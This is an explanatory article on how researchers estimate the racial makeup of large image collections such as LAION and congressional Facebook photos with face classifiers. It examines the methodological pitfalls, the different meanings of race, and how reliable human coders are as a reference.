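# Measuring the racial composition of image collections with face classifiers

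## How is the racial composition of an image collection measured?

The racial composition of an image collection is the share of people in its images who belong to each racial group. Large collections rarely come with that information, so researchers estimate it. Software finds the people in each picture, a classifier assigns each person a racial category, and the researchers count the people in each category. Anastasopoulos, Badani and colleagues (2016) used this method in *Photographic home styles in Congress* on about 192,000 photographs from the Facebook pages of members of the US Congress. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* for LAION-400M, a public set of some 400 million captioned web images used to train AI models.

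The congressional study examined whether politicians post pictures with people who resemble their voters, and the LAION-400M audit examined how much of the bias in AI models comes from their training pictures. Both use nearly the same steps, which go wrong in nearly the same places.

### From pictures to faces

An audit rarely covers the whole collection. The LAION datasets are lists of links, and links stop working over time. When Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, drew 1,004,277 links from LAION-5B, a larger successor to LAION-400M, they could retrieve only 464,161 images, or 46%. The content of the rest is unknown. If links to Indian news sites stop working sooner than links to American shops, the retrieved images will include too few Indians, and no later step can correct this. Social media platforms also limit how much researchers may download. For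 *Understanding the Political Ideology of Legislators from Social Media Images* (2019), researchers wanted the Facebook photographs of all 535 members of Congress, but because of Facebook's restrictions they could get those of only 319.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues report a margin of error of ±0.51 percentage points for their shares, using the usual formula, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), with p = 0.5 and n = 37,331, the number of faces in their smaller subsample. This margin covers only random sampling error, so it would be just as narrow if every dead link had shown a Black person or if the classifier had mislabelled a third of the faces.

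A detector then draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each face or each whole person. A face detector misses people who have turned away from the camera. A person detector includes them, but their race cannot be judged from behind. The detector also gives each box a confidence score, and researchers choose the minimum score for keeping a box. Girrbach and colleagues chose a low minimum, 0.25, to miss few people. One annotator then checked 200 images and found that 82.5% were correct, 10% had a box around something that was not a person, and 7.5% had a person without a box.

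Researchers next discard small boxes, which contain too little detail to classify. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues discarded faces under 48 × 48 pixels, and Girrbach and colleagues discarded boxes with a side under 30 pixels. The 30-pixel limit came from a test of gender labels, which stopped agreeing well with human labels below that size, and classifying race may well require more pixels than classifying gender. A size limit also removes more people from crowds and backgrounds than from portraits. If a collection shows White people mostly in portraits and Asian people mostly in street scenes, the measurement will overstate the share of White people.

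The classifier receives each remaining face as a crop, either tight around the face or loose enough to include some background. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, tested both crops on vision-language models, which take images and text as input. For one of the weaker models, the looser crop raised accuracy on race by almost 14 percentage points overall and by 24 points for East Asian faces. Conventional models, which write their answers word by word, were less sensitive to the choice of crop. The extra accuracy came from the surroundings, so the resulting labels are poorly suited to studying which surroundings each group appears in.

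### Two kinds of classifier

The older kind of classifier is a network trained on labelled faces. The best-known example is from *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019), which gathered 108,501 photographs, mostly from Flickr, and trained a network to reproduce their labels. The photographs were balanced across seven groups (White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino), whereas earlier face datasets had consisted largely of White people. Once trained, such a network takes little compute to run and always gives the same crop the same label. However, it assigns every crop to one of its seven groups, even if the face is blurred or the person's parents come from two different groups.

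Two such networks can also disagree. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues ran FairFace and another popular tool, DeepFace, on the same 79,902 faces. Both put the White share at 50 to 60%, but FairFace classified more people as Middle Eastern and fewer as Asian than DeepFace did. FairFace put the male share at 57 to 61%, while DeepFace put it above 70%. That gap of about ten points is much larger than a margin of ±0.51. The training pictures may be one reason for such gaps. Anastasopoulos and colleagues trained their network on celebrity photographs and school yearbooks, and found it less accurate on Facebook pictures.

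The newer kind is a vision-language model, which the researcher questions with a written prompt. The prompt in the LAION-400M audit asks for the race of the person in the image, tells the model to answer only if there are visual cues, and offers eight options, the last for images where race is unclear or no person is visible. Researchers can change the categories by editing the prompt, without a new training set. But irrelevant details can affect the answer. Models may favour one letter over another in a list of options, so Girrbach and colleagues shuffled the options for every image.

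The best model that Atabuzzaman and Thomas tested matched the reference label 69% of the time on a balanced set of about 2,000 FairFace photographs. It was a small model by late-2026 standards, and larger ones may do better. The errors were systematic. Two of the models labelled between 73 and 84% of the Southeast Asian faces as East Asian.

Some vision-language models also refuse to answer. In tests for *VISTA* (2026), Phi-3.5-Vision refused to describe 49% of Middle Eastern and 65% of Asian people, and Qwen2-VL refused for 35% of Black and 51% of Asian people. An audit that relied on Qwen2-VL could therefore leave a larger share of Asian people than of Black people out of its count. Four other models refused about 2% of the time or less. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study of guessing race and gender from names, offers a useful way to account for refusals. It separates coverage (the share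 of cases that get a label) from conditional accuracy (the share of those labels that are right), and multiplies the two to get total accuracy. A model that labels half the cases and gets 90% of them right has a total accuracy of 45%. In that study, every rewording of the prompt that reduced refusals also reduced conditional accuracy.

Researchers can combine the two kinds. In the LAION-400M audit, three vision-language models labelled a sample. The researchers then trained a network on the boxes where all three agreed, and this network labelled everything else.

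### From scores to shares

A trained network does not put out a race. It puts out a score for each group, and, as Joo and Steinert-Threlkeld, in *Image as Data*, explain, a formula called softmax turns the scores x₁ to xₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(xₖ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

Researchers usually treat these numbers as probabilities and take the group with the highest one as the label, a "hard" label.

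Counting hard labels discards the probabilities the network assigns to each group. If the network gives each of 100 faces a probability of 0.6 for White and 0.4 for Latino, counting hard labels yields 100 White people and no Latinos, whereas adding up the probabilities yields 60 and 40. The sum of probabilities is the better estimate if the network is calibrated, meaning that among faces given 0.6 for White, about 60% really are White. Networks are often not calibrated on a new collection. If a network was trained on equal numbers of faces from seven groups, including White and Latino, its probabilities for Latino will tend to be too high in a mostly White collection.

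Dropping the uncertain faces doesn't solve the problem either. When Girrbach and colleagues accepted only labels with a high score, the White share rose further.

The result also depends on how the labels are grouped and counted. For its evaluation of generated images, *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) puts White, Middle Eastern and Latino people into a single category, so replacing every Latino person in a set of images with a White person would not change the result. The choice of denominator matters too. In the LAION-400M audit, about 28% of all boxes are labeled White, but more than half of all boxes are labeled "unclear", so White people make up more than half of the boxes that have a race label. The totals also count appearances rather than people, so a senator who appears in 500 photographs is counted 500 times.

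### Checking the labels

To measure a classifier's error rate, researchers compare its labels with reference labels, which they treat as correct. These may come from the people themselves, from records or from human coders. For FairFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo showed each photograph to three crowd workers and accepted a label if at least two agreed. If all three differed, they asked three more workers and discarded the photograph if those workers could not agree either. They later rechecked by hand the labels that differed from a trained model's predictions. Accuracy on FairFace photographs therefore measures how well a classifier matches human judgments of faces that people can agree on, but a web collection also includes faces that they can't.

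Suppose a classifier has labelled 100 faces, of which 20 are Latino according to the reference labels (the figures are invented):

| | Classifier: Latino | Classifier: not Latino | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: Latino | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Reference: not Latino | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

This is a confusion matrix. The classifier's sensitivity for Latinos is the share of them it labels Latino, 12 out of 20, or 60%. Its false positive rate is the share of everyone else it labels Latino, 8 out of 80, or 10%.

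The classifier gets 84 of the 100 labels right, but one that never used the label "Latino" would get 80 right. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both sides assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. Here pₑ is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The classifier that never uses "Latino" gets a kappa of 0. The same formula can be used to compare two human coders.

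In the bottom row, the classifier labelled 20 faces as Latino, which is the correct number only because the eight it missed and the eight it wrongly added happen to cancel out. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate, a collection with 5% Latino faces would be measured as 12.5% Latino (60% of 5 plus 10% of 95). Accuracy would rise to 88.5%, while kappa would fall to 0.29, because both depend on the mix of faces in the test as well as on the classifier.

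With seven groups, the matrix has seven rows and seven columns, and the false positive rate for Latinos becomes an average over the other six groups. If a classifier often mistakes Middle Eastern faces for Latino ones but rarely mistakes Black faces for them, its false positive rate for Latinos will be higher in a collection with many Middle Eastern people, even though the classifier has not changed.

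### Composition, association and performance

Besides composition, an audit may report association, meaning which groups appear with which words or with which other features of a picture. Girrbach and colleagues take the images whose captions contain crime-related words and compare each group's share of them with its share of the whole dataset. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues use Ducher's Z, which ranges from −1 to 1 and compares how often two attributes occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. They report −0.32 for women and the label "Middle Eastern", meaning there are about a third fewer Middle Eastern women than the separate shares of women and of Middle Eastern people would imply.

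An audit may also report how well a classifier works on faces of each race. When Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their network on three collections from outside its training data, it classified gender correctly for 96% of White, 95% of Black and 90% of East Asian faces. The race labels are used here only to sort the faces into groups, but they have to be correct, because mixing up the groups usually makes a real gap between them look smaller than it is.

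A classifier can be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another. In the table above, the measured composition is exactly right. But if the eight people wrongly labelled Latino all come from pictures with "Mexico" in the caption, because the classifier picks up on the background, the measured association between Latinos and the word "Mexico" will be too strong. Conversely, a classifier that finds half of the Latino faces in any set of pictures, and never labels anyone else Latino, will report half the true share. Yet it will correctly show that one collection has twice as many Latinos as another, or that Latinos are twice as common with some word as they are overall.

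A single classifier's accuracy can vary widely by attribute and by group. Averaged over the three outside collections, FairFace labelled gender correctly for 95.7% of faces, and race correctly for 92.8% of White and 81.5% of Black faces, but for only 37.6% of Southeast Asian and 24.7% of Latino faces. An auditor could reasonably use it to estimate the rough gender balance, and perhaps the White share, but hardly to count Latinos. Comparisons between collections are also unreliable for the smaller groups, because the classifier's sensitivity varies between collections. FairFace correctly labelled 15% of the Southeast Asian faces in news photographs and 51% of those in the protest pictures, so two collections with the same Southeast Asian share could easily appear to have very different shares.

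## Which meaning of race can a photograph measure?

When Kärkkäinen and Joo scored their network on Latino faces, they counted a label as correct if it matched the judgement of crowd workers who had looked at the same photographs. Nobody asked the people in the photographs, many of whom might have answered differently. The race a person reports and the race strangers see are separate facts about that person, and for some groups they differ more often than they agree.

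### Roth's dimensions of race

*The multiple dimensions of race* (Roth, 2016) distinguishes at least six variables that the word "race" can refer to: racial identity, self-classification, observed race, reflected race, phenotype and ancestry. These correlate but are not the same, and which one a study uses can change how much racial inequality it finds. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) applies these distinctions to research on whether software treats social groups fairly. It leaves out ancestry because geneticists and sociologists object to calling it race. For each of the others, the table gives the usual measures and uses, and the evidence an image contains.

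| Dimension | Usual measure | Questions that need it | Evidence in a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Open survey question | Voting, political mobilisation, social networks | Very little |
| Self-classification | Boxes on a form | Population change, disease rates | Indirect, where looks predict the answer |
| Observed race, from appearance | An interviewer's first impression | Racial profiling, discrimination in public | Direct |
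| Observed race, from interaction | An interviewer's judgement after talking to the person | Discrimination at work and in housing | Partial: a caption may give a name, but no picture has an accent |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination, how people come to identify | None |
| Phenotype | Skin tone, hair, shape of nose and lips | Discrimination, differences in income or sentencing | Direct, though lighting distorts it |

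People can describe their identity in their own words, but a form limits them to its categories, which change over time. US census-takers judged race by looking until 1960, when the census began asking people to classify themselves. A 1997 revision of the federal standard let them choose more than one race. People's answers also change. Hanna and colleagues cite work by the sociologists Saperstein and Penner, who found that people may report a lighter race after their income rises and a darker one after unemployment or prison. So even a perfect face classifier could not recover a single self-reported race for someone who has given two different answers in ten years.

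A photograph is evidence of how people classify themselves only to the extent that their looks predict it, and this varies by group. In a US health survey described in *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*, observers agreed with the self-reports of 98% of White and 96% of Black participants, but only 35% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. *Self-identified Race and Ethnicity and How this is Perceived* compares self-identified race with reflected race, the race people think others see, for 23,010 US prisoners. The two differed for 12% of White, 16% of Black and 63% of Latino prisoners, and about half of the Latinos thought others would describe them as multiracial. Prisoners don't represent the whole country, and their beliefs about what others see may be wrong, but these results are consistent with the health survey's. An auditor can therefore substitute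 one meaning of race for another without much harm when counting White or Black people, but not when counting Latinos or Pacific Islanders.

Hanna and colleagues remark in a footnote that computer vision merges appearance-based observed race with phenotype, because a vision system has only visible features to work from. This is true of a classifier's input but much less true of its output, because the network learned to reproduce human labels, and people apply local convention when they turn a set of features into a word like "Latino". A race classifier therefore predicts observed race, while a network trained to estimate skin tone or nose width would measure phenotype. Hanna and colleagues also warn researchers not to equate observed race with phenotype.

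### What is shown and who was photographed

An audit of news photographs might have to decide whether to count a dark-skinned Dominican baseball player as Latino, which is what he calls himself, or as Black, which is how most American readers see him.

If the audit is about depiction, an auditor should count the player as Black. Such an audit measures what viewers, or a model trained on the pictures, could learn from them about each group, such as who appears as a surgeon or next to the word "thief". The photograph will influence readers' ideas about Black people, however the player would describe his own race. But if the caption gives his name as Hernández, some readers will change their minds about his race, which brings the measurement closer to Roth's interaction-based race. An auditor of captioned images therefore has to decide whether to assume that viewers read the captions, and using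 a classifier that receives only a cropped face means assuming that they don't.

In an audit of who was photographed, the player counts as Latino. This kind of audit checks whether the collection draws evenly on the population or leaves some communities out. It usually compares the collection with census figures, which record how people classify themselves.

Auditors confuse self-identified race with perceived race whenever they compare classifier counts with census shares. In a city where 20% of residents call themselves Latino, a perfectly random sample of residents' photographs would also be about 20% Latino by self-identification. If observers labeled only 37% of those people Latino, the rate the prisoners expected, the measured share would be about 7%. An audit would then wrongly report that the collection underrepresented Latinos by more than half. The 37% is only a rough guide to what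 real observers would do, but any rate well below 100% would produce the same kind of error.

Comparing perceived race with population figures is more reliable for some groups than for others. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers label 1,000 faces from FFHQ, a set of 70,000 Flickr portraits used to train image generators. The workers labelled 4% of the faces Black, which Maluleke and colleagues call an under-representation of the global Black population. Sub-Saharan Africa alone has about 15% of the world's people, so no plausible disagreement over who looks Black could account for the difference. The same argument about Latinos would be much less reliable.

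### How FairFace got its seven groups

Auditors usually take their categories from a training set, often FairFace. For example, *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of what vision-language models associate with healthcare jobs, uses FairFace because it is balanced and has fine-grained groups.

Kärkkäinen and Joo started from what they describe as the US Census Bureau's classification: White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American, and Latino. They then separated out Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people because these groups "look clearly distinct". They dropped Pacific Islanders and Native Americans because they found very few such faces. FairFace still gives a Samoan or Navajo face one of its seven remaining labels, so an audit that relies on it cannot show that a collection has no Native Americans.

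To balance the groups, they first had workers label 7,125 faces drawn at random from a very large Flickr collection. They used these labels to estimate the racial mix of each country's photographs and adjusted how many they took from each country. Once they had enough White faces from the United States and Europe, they stopped sampling there. This balanced the groups, but it probably also made race correlate with location. If the White faces come mostly from rich Western countries and many of the others from elsewhere, a network can learn to predict race from differences in cameras, light or haircuts. Those cues would mislead it on photographs all taken in Chicago, for example.

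Kärkkäinen and Joo concede in their earlier preprint that race "is not a discrete concept" and has to be defined before anyone collects data. They define it physically, as what human annotators can judge from appearance. This definition suits a dataset of photographs, but not every one of the seven groups.

### Latino and Middle Eastern

When Kärkkäinen and Joo chose their groups, the US census did not count Latino as a race. As *Color disparities in cognitive aging among Puerto Ricans on the archipelago* explains, the census asks about Latino or Hispanic identity in one question and race in another, so a Latino person may be White, Black, Asian or any other race on the list. Kärkkäinen and Joo know that many people regard Latino as an ethnicity, and give the example of Asian immigrants in Latin America, but they treat it as a race that annotators can judge from the face.

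Taken literally, this definition classifies a Peruvian with four Japanese grandparents as East Asian, a Black Cuban as Black and a blond Argentine as White. "Latino" then covers only people who look Latino to a crowd worker. Feliciano (2016) found in *Shades of Race* that observers of dating-site photographs do use the category, mainly for people with medium skin. But it covers a recognisable type, and a large part of the Latino population falls outside it.

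Self-reports have the opposite limitation, since they can miss how other people see someone. In *Racial Mismatch*, Roth (2010) used interviews with 60 Dominican and Puerto Rican migrants in New York to argue that data on self-identified race tend to miss the discrimination Hispanics face because of how they look. If shopkeepers treat a dark-skinned Dominican as Black, a dataset that records only "Hispanic" will not show it. So there is no general answer to whether the baseball player should be labeled Latino or Black, and if a scheme makes the two labels mutually exclusive, one of the audits will label him wrongly.

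"Middle Eastern" has a different defect. It names a region, and faces do not change at the region's borders with Europe, Africa and South Asia. Kärkkäinen and Joo justify the category by its distinct appearance, but they also grant that Middle Eastern faces resemble White ones, and they class Middle Eastern as a subdivision of White when they compare datasets. American courts had the same trouble under federal law that tied naturalisation to race until 1952. Hanna and colleagues recount how people could cite Iranians both for and against a claim to be White.

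Leaving out a category changes other groups' figures too. Suppose a collection has 50 White, 10 Middle Eastern, 10 Latino and 30 other faces per hundred. With FairFace's groups, it is 50% White. A scheme with no Middle Eastern or Latino category must put those 20 faces in other groups, and if most of them are labeled White, the White share approaches 70%.

### Do datasets with the same labels mean the same thing?

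Two datasets that both have a category called "White" may not put the same people in it. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested this on four datasets used in research on bias in face software: FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW. They reduced the datasets to four shared categories, Black, White, Asian and South Asian. The test therefore leaves out the categories Latino and Middle Eastern, which are probably the hardest cases.

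They trained a separate network of the same design on 80% of the faces in each dataset. They reason that a network that learns a dataset's labels also learns roughly the rules the annotators followed, so comparing the labels the networks give the same face is a way to compare those rules.

| Trained on | Faces in the dataset | Accuracy on its own held-out faces | Average accuracy on the other three |
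|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 20,000 | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 71,781 | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 9,906 | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 40,573 | 93.0% | 80.8% |

The datasets clearly have a lot in common, since guessing among four categories would match only about 25% of the labels. But every network did worse on datasets it wasn't trained on, and the one trained on BFW reproduced only 64% of FairFace's labels. This could be because the datasets' labeling rules conflict or because the faces were unlike those used in training. BFW's 20,000 photographs show just 800 people, so they may include no faces like many of those in FairFace.

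To tell these explanations apart, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three non-overlapping parts, trained a network on each part, and checked how well the three networks agreed on faces from the other datasets. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but for more than two coders. On average, these networks agreed more than the four networks trained on full datasets. If unfamiliarity were the cause, they should have agreed less, because each had only a third of the training data. On FairFace's faces, kappa was 0.60 among networks from the same dataset, against 0.55 among the four full networks, and on LAOFIW's faces it was 0.78 against 0.71. Only the networks trained on parts of LAOFIW, the smallest dataset, agreed less with one another than the four full networks did.

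Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets contain conflicting rules for assigning race, but their experiment only partly supports this. Networks trained on three parts of one dataset may well make the same mistake about an unfamiliar face because those parts share a source of photographs as well as a set of rules. The improvements are also small, between 3 and 9%. Whatever the cause, the choice of training set changes the labels, which is what matters to an auditor.

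The networks also disagree more about some people than others. BFW and RFW contain several photographs of each person, so Khan and Fu added up the labels each person received. A person with 25 photographs gets 100 labels from the four networks, and if 90 of them are "White", the score is 0.9. Every category had some people on whom the networks agreed almost completely and others on whom they split in picture after picture. If the errors were random, most people would have received a few stray labels instead. More photographs of the same person therefore won't average out these errors.

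Agreement was highest for faces labelled Black, with a kappa of 0.78 averaged over the four datasets, followed by Asian at 0.73, South Asian at 0.645 and White at 0.615. The low average for White comes from BFW and especially FairFace, where White faces scored 0.44. In LAOFIW and RFW, agreement was lowest for South Asian faces. Khan and Fu advise interpreting such scores mainly by comparing them with one another.

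Khan and Fu suspected that Black is the easiest category because the datasets contain only a narrow range of Black faces. To check, they gathered small sets of photographs of eight ethnic groups, two for each region, chosen because they live far apart.

| Region | Ethnic group (faces) | Kappa | Ethnic group (faces) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian (46) | 0.89 | Ethiopian (49) | 0.58 |
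| Europe | Icelandic (27) | 0.94 | Sardinian (36) | 0.49 |
| South Asia | Bengali (47) | 0.70 | Balochi (27) | 0.35 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean (34) | 0.96 | Filipino (32) | 0.47 |

In each region, the networks agreed on one group far more than on the other. Khan and Fu take this as evidence that the categories encode stereotypes of Black people as looking West African and White people as looking Nordic. Most of the African diaspora in the United States comes from West or Central Africa, so datasets full of American photographs would contain few faces like those of Ethiopians.

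These samples are tiny and come from festivals, travel photography and lists of public figures. The Balochi result may arise because the Baloch live in Iran as well as Pakistan, and a scheme without a Middle Eastern category has no good label for many of them. But the gap between Gambians and Ethiopians is probably too wide to be chance. That gap also means that high agreement on a category doesn't prove the category works, since networks trained on the same stereotype will make the same mistakes.

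### Comparing audits that use different training sets

Suppose one team measures a dataset with a FairFace-trained network and finds 60% White faces, while another measures a different dataset with an RFW-trained network and finds 70%. Readers can't tell from the published shares whether the ten-point difference comes from the datasets or the networks. People tend to quote the White share from an audit, but White was the category with the least agreement on average in Khan and Fu's test. Comparisons of the Black share are safer, at least between collections that show similar Black populations. The measured Black share of a collection drawn mostly from Ethiopian news sites would depend a good deal on the choice of network.

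It is better to run both networks on a sample from each collection than to run one network on both collections. Using one network removes the conflict between training sets but leaves that network's stereotypes in place, so a collection with many Filipinos could still come out less Asian than one with equally many Koreans. If both networks put the collections in the same order, the finding does not depend on the choice of training set, but if the order flips, there is no finding. Agreement is still weak reassurance, for the reason the Ethiopian faces show, but the check is easy to run and would catch the worst cases.

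### Perceived race as the stated target

One reply is that an auditor need not claim to know anyone's real race. Maluleke and colleagues take this position, stating that their study concerns only race as annotators perceive it, because visual features are not enough to establish more than that.

People discriminate based on the race they see, so for many purposes perceived race is the variable of interest and self-reported race is a poor substitute. *Investigating the Relationship between Socially-Assigned Ethnicity, Racial Discrimination and Health Advantage* found that people in New Zealand whom others took for European reported less racial discrimination. People who identified as European also reported less, so the study does not show that only perception matters. In *Unsettled identities amid settled classifications?*, Roth argues that sociologists should study how people classify one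 another's race as a field of its own. Perceived race is also the only option for the output of image generators, because a generated face belongs to nobody and so has no self-identified race.

With the target defined this way, an audit of depiction counts the baseball player as Black if viewers see him as Black, even if he would describe himself differently. This also makes human labels a sensible reference, whereas before they were a substitute for self-reports that nobody had collected.

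Perceived race depends on who is perceiving it. *Socially-assigned race and health*, a review of health studies, notes that surveys of reflected race seldom ask who the perceiver is and tend to assume that the dominant group's judgement is the one that matters. Image audits have the same gap. As Khan and Fu point out, a person who is Black in the United States may not be Black in Brazil. An audit based on FairFace roughly estimates the share of faces that Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the late 2010s would have called Latino when given seven options. That may be close to how American newspaper readers would see the faces, but it is an odd thing to measure for a model built for users in São Paulo, even if the results are labelled "perceived" race.

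Nor does the word repair a comparison with census data. An audit that calls its target perceived race on page 3 and sets the result beside population shares on page 9 has gone back to treating the two as one variable. Readers will do the same even when the authors don't. Hanna and colleagues recall that geneticists have long warned against reading genetic ancestry as race, and that customers of DNA-testing companies do it regardless. (Some critics hold that labelling faces by race at all makes race look like a fact of nature, an objection that no choice of adjective can meet.)

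Perceptions of race may also vary too much between observers to count as one target. To limit this disagreement, Maluleke and colleagues merged FairFace's seven groups into three: Black, white, and "Non-Black or Non-white". Even then, when they had new workers label 1,000 FairFace faces, only 76% of the labels matched the originals. The merger was reasonable for their purpose, because they wanted to compare Black and white faces, and confusion was lowest between those two groups. It is a much bigger problem for an audit of composition. The third category contains most of the world's people, including Latinos and Middle Easterners, so an audit that uses it can't report separate figures for the groups that are hardest to measure.

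## Do human coders agree on race, and can they serve as the standard?

Auditors can rarely ask the people in a web collection their race, so they usually take their reference labels from human coders. This works if the coders agree and if the label they agree on is the one the audit needs. American coders mostly meet both conditions for people who identify only as Black or only as White, but they often fail at least one for Latinos and for people of more than one race.

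### Coders and online daters

Feliciano used 4,676 profiles that people living near Los Angeles, Chicago, Atlanta or New York had posted on the dating site Match.com in 2011. The daters had all described themselves as White, Black or Latino, and could tick more than one box. At least seven students, from a pool of 29 at a university in Southern California, then guessed each dater's race from the photographs, choosing from White, Black, Latino, Asian, other or "don't know".

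| Daters' own description (number) | Coders choosing White | Coders choosing Black | Coders choosing Latino | Daters with no 60% majority for any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White (1,458) | 92% | 0.3% | 6% | 6% |
| Black (1,336) | 0.3% | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Latino (1,158) | 11% | 5% | 80% | 11% |
| Latino and White (213) | 36% | 2% | 58% | 30% |
| Black and Latino (102) | 0.3% | 77% | 18% | 19% |
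| Black and White (42) | 14% | 67% | 15% | 36% |

Coders agreed almost unanimously on daters who had ticked only Black or only White. They agreed less about Latinos, and least about some of the daters who had ticked two boxes. Coders were instructed to choose "other" for multiracial people and write in the races, but they rarely did. Only 4% of the votes on daters who had ticked both Black and White were for anything other than the three main groups.

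The coders classified 80% of Latino daters as Latino, more than twice the share of Latino prisoners (37%) who thought others saw them as Latino. In a city where 20% of residents call themselves Latino, an audit would find about 16% at the coders' rate and 7% at the prisoners' rate, plus any other residents whom the coders took for Latino. The 80% rate is probably too high for ordinary web images, because daters choose their own photographs and may pick ones with cues to their identity. Feliciano also could not rule out that some coders had glanced at the profile text, which gave the dater's race.

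### Interviewers

Interviewers who meet people face to face also do well with Black and White respondents and much worse with everyone else. *Aspects of Measuring Race* (Smith, 2001) analysed the 2000 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults in which interviewers wrote down each respondent's race before asking about it. The first race respondents then gave on the census question matched the interviewer's record for about 98% of those recorded as White, 97% of those recorded as Black and 58% of those recorded as some other race.

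The interviewers also recorded how sure they were. They had "no doubt" about 90% of respondents, and where they had some doubt, the match with the census question fell from 96% to 78%. A coder's doubt is therefore a useful warning, but confidence is less informative. Among respondents whom interviewers had classed as some other race without any doubt, only 65% gave a matching answer.

The interviewers' form offered White, Black and "other", with a space to write in the race. Interviewers recorded 61% of the respondents who said they were of Hispanic origin as White and only 27% as Hispanic. Feliciano's students, whose options included Latino, gave Latino daters that label 80% of the time. The two samples differ in other ways, but much of the gap probably comes from the options on the form. *Measuring Race by Observation and Self-Identification* (Smith 1997) describes an earlier trial in which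 interviewers had to explain each mismatch between their own label and the respondent's. More than a third of the mismatches involved Hispanic respondents, and one interviewer wrote, "Hispanic is not a race and yet he says it is". An interviewer and a respondent could agree about what the respondent looked like and still disagree about what the word "race" covers, and more coders or sharper photographs will not resolve that disagreement.

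In *Double-Checking the Race Box* (2006), Saperstein used the same survey to test whether such mismatches matter for research on inequality. According to Feliciano, interviewers matched the self-reports of over 97% of Black and White respondents but only half of the "others". Observed and self-reported race gave substantively different results in Saperstein's analysis of income differences, because mismatches were related to respondents' education, age and immigrant generation. An auditor therefore can't assume that the people coders misjudge are a random subset of their group, or that they appear in the same sorts of pictures as the rest.

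### What the coders can see

Coders often rely on more than the face. Edgar, Daneshvari and colleagues (2011), in *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics*, had eight observers judge the race of 1,919 orthodontic patients from Albuquerque, New Mexico, with at least two observers for each patient. The observers all used the same files, which held each patient's name, address, and photographs of the face and teeth. When one observer chose African American, the other agreed 96% of the time, compared with 94% for European American and 75% for Native American. When the second observer disagreed with a choice of Native American, they mostly chose Hispanic.

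Agreement between observers was high, with a kappa of 0.89 for Asian patients and 0.87 for Hispanic patients. But the observers also marked which clues they had used, and for these two groups the clue they agreed on most reliably was the patient's name. Coders who see only a cropped face do not have this clue, so an auditor should not expect the same agreement from them.

Clothes can influence coders too. In *Looking the Part*, Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011) showed 34 students computer-generated faces in either business clothes or a janitor's uniform. Each face came in 13 versions, running from clearly White to clearly Black, and the students pressed a key for one race or the other. The janitor's uniform raised the odds of a "Black" answer by about a fifth. This effect was small, roughly equal to moving the face a sixth of the way from one version to the next, but it grew as the faces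 became more ambiguous. In a second experiment, 21 students answered with a mouse. Even when they chose "White" for a face in a janitor's uniform, the cursor tended to bend a little towards "Black" on the way.

Coders who can see clothes will therefore tend to exaggerate links between race and occupation. An auditor studying which groups appear in which jobs should show coders only the face, but one studying how viewers perceive the people in a collection should show the whole picture, because viewers see the clothes too. If the classifier receives a tight crop and the coders see the whole picture, that difference will cause some of the disagreement between them.

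Race labels also vary outside the laboratory. In *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, Gera and Pierson (2024) studied 805,443 drivers whom state police in Arizona, Colorado or Texas had stopped more than once. Officers recorded 9% of them as different races at different stops, and three-quarters of those drivers were recorded as White at one stop and Hispanic at another. Officers were also more likely to search the same driver when they recorded the driver as Hispanic. Gera and Pierson interpret this as bias in deciding whom to search, but they grant that the search may sometimes come first and change how the officer sees the driver. Either way, a single observer's label depends partly on the occasion.

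### Who the coders are

Feliciano's coders were 24 women and five men, and the results suggest that this gender mix affected the labels. Her model predicts that an all-male panel would label 45% of daters Latino and 18% White, compared with 20% and 34% for an all-female panel. These figures are shaky because women made up 83% of a dater's coders on average, so the prediction for all-male panels extends far beyond most of the data. Also, none of the five men was White, and one or two unusual coders among them could account for much of the difference.

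The results on coders' race have the same weakness. The model predicts that the share of daters without a clear label would rise from 8% with no Black coders to 19% with 60% Black coders. But Feliciano had only two Black coders, so no panel of seven could have been more than 29% Black.

Feliciano found no sign that coders favoured their own group. But she reports that in the web survey described in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Harris, 2002), White, Asian and multiracial observers were more likely than others to place people in their own group. This may be because Harris deliberately chose ambiguous photographs. In both studies, observers of every race labelled about the same share of people Black, so the choice of coders probably matters little for counting Black people, but it could well change the number of Latinos and Whites.

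### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. Agreement between coders is evidence only of reliability. The orthodontic files contained no self-reports, so Edgar and colleagues could measure how often two observers chose the same race, but not how often the patient would have chosen it too. Feliciano had the daters' own answers, and found that on average 77% of coders labelled daters who identified as both Black and Latino as Black. The coders agreed fairly well, but their label left out that these daters also identified as Latino.

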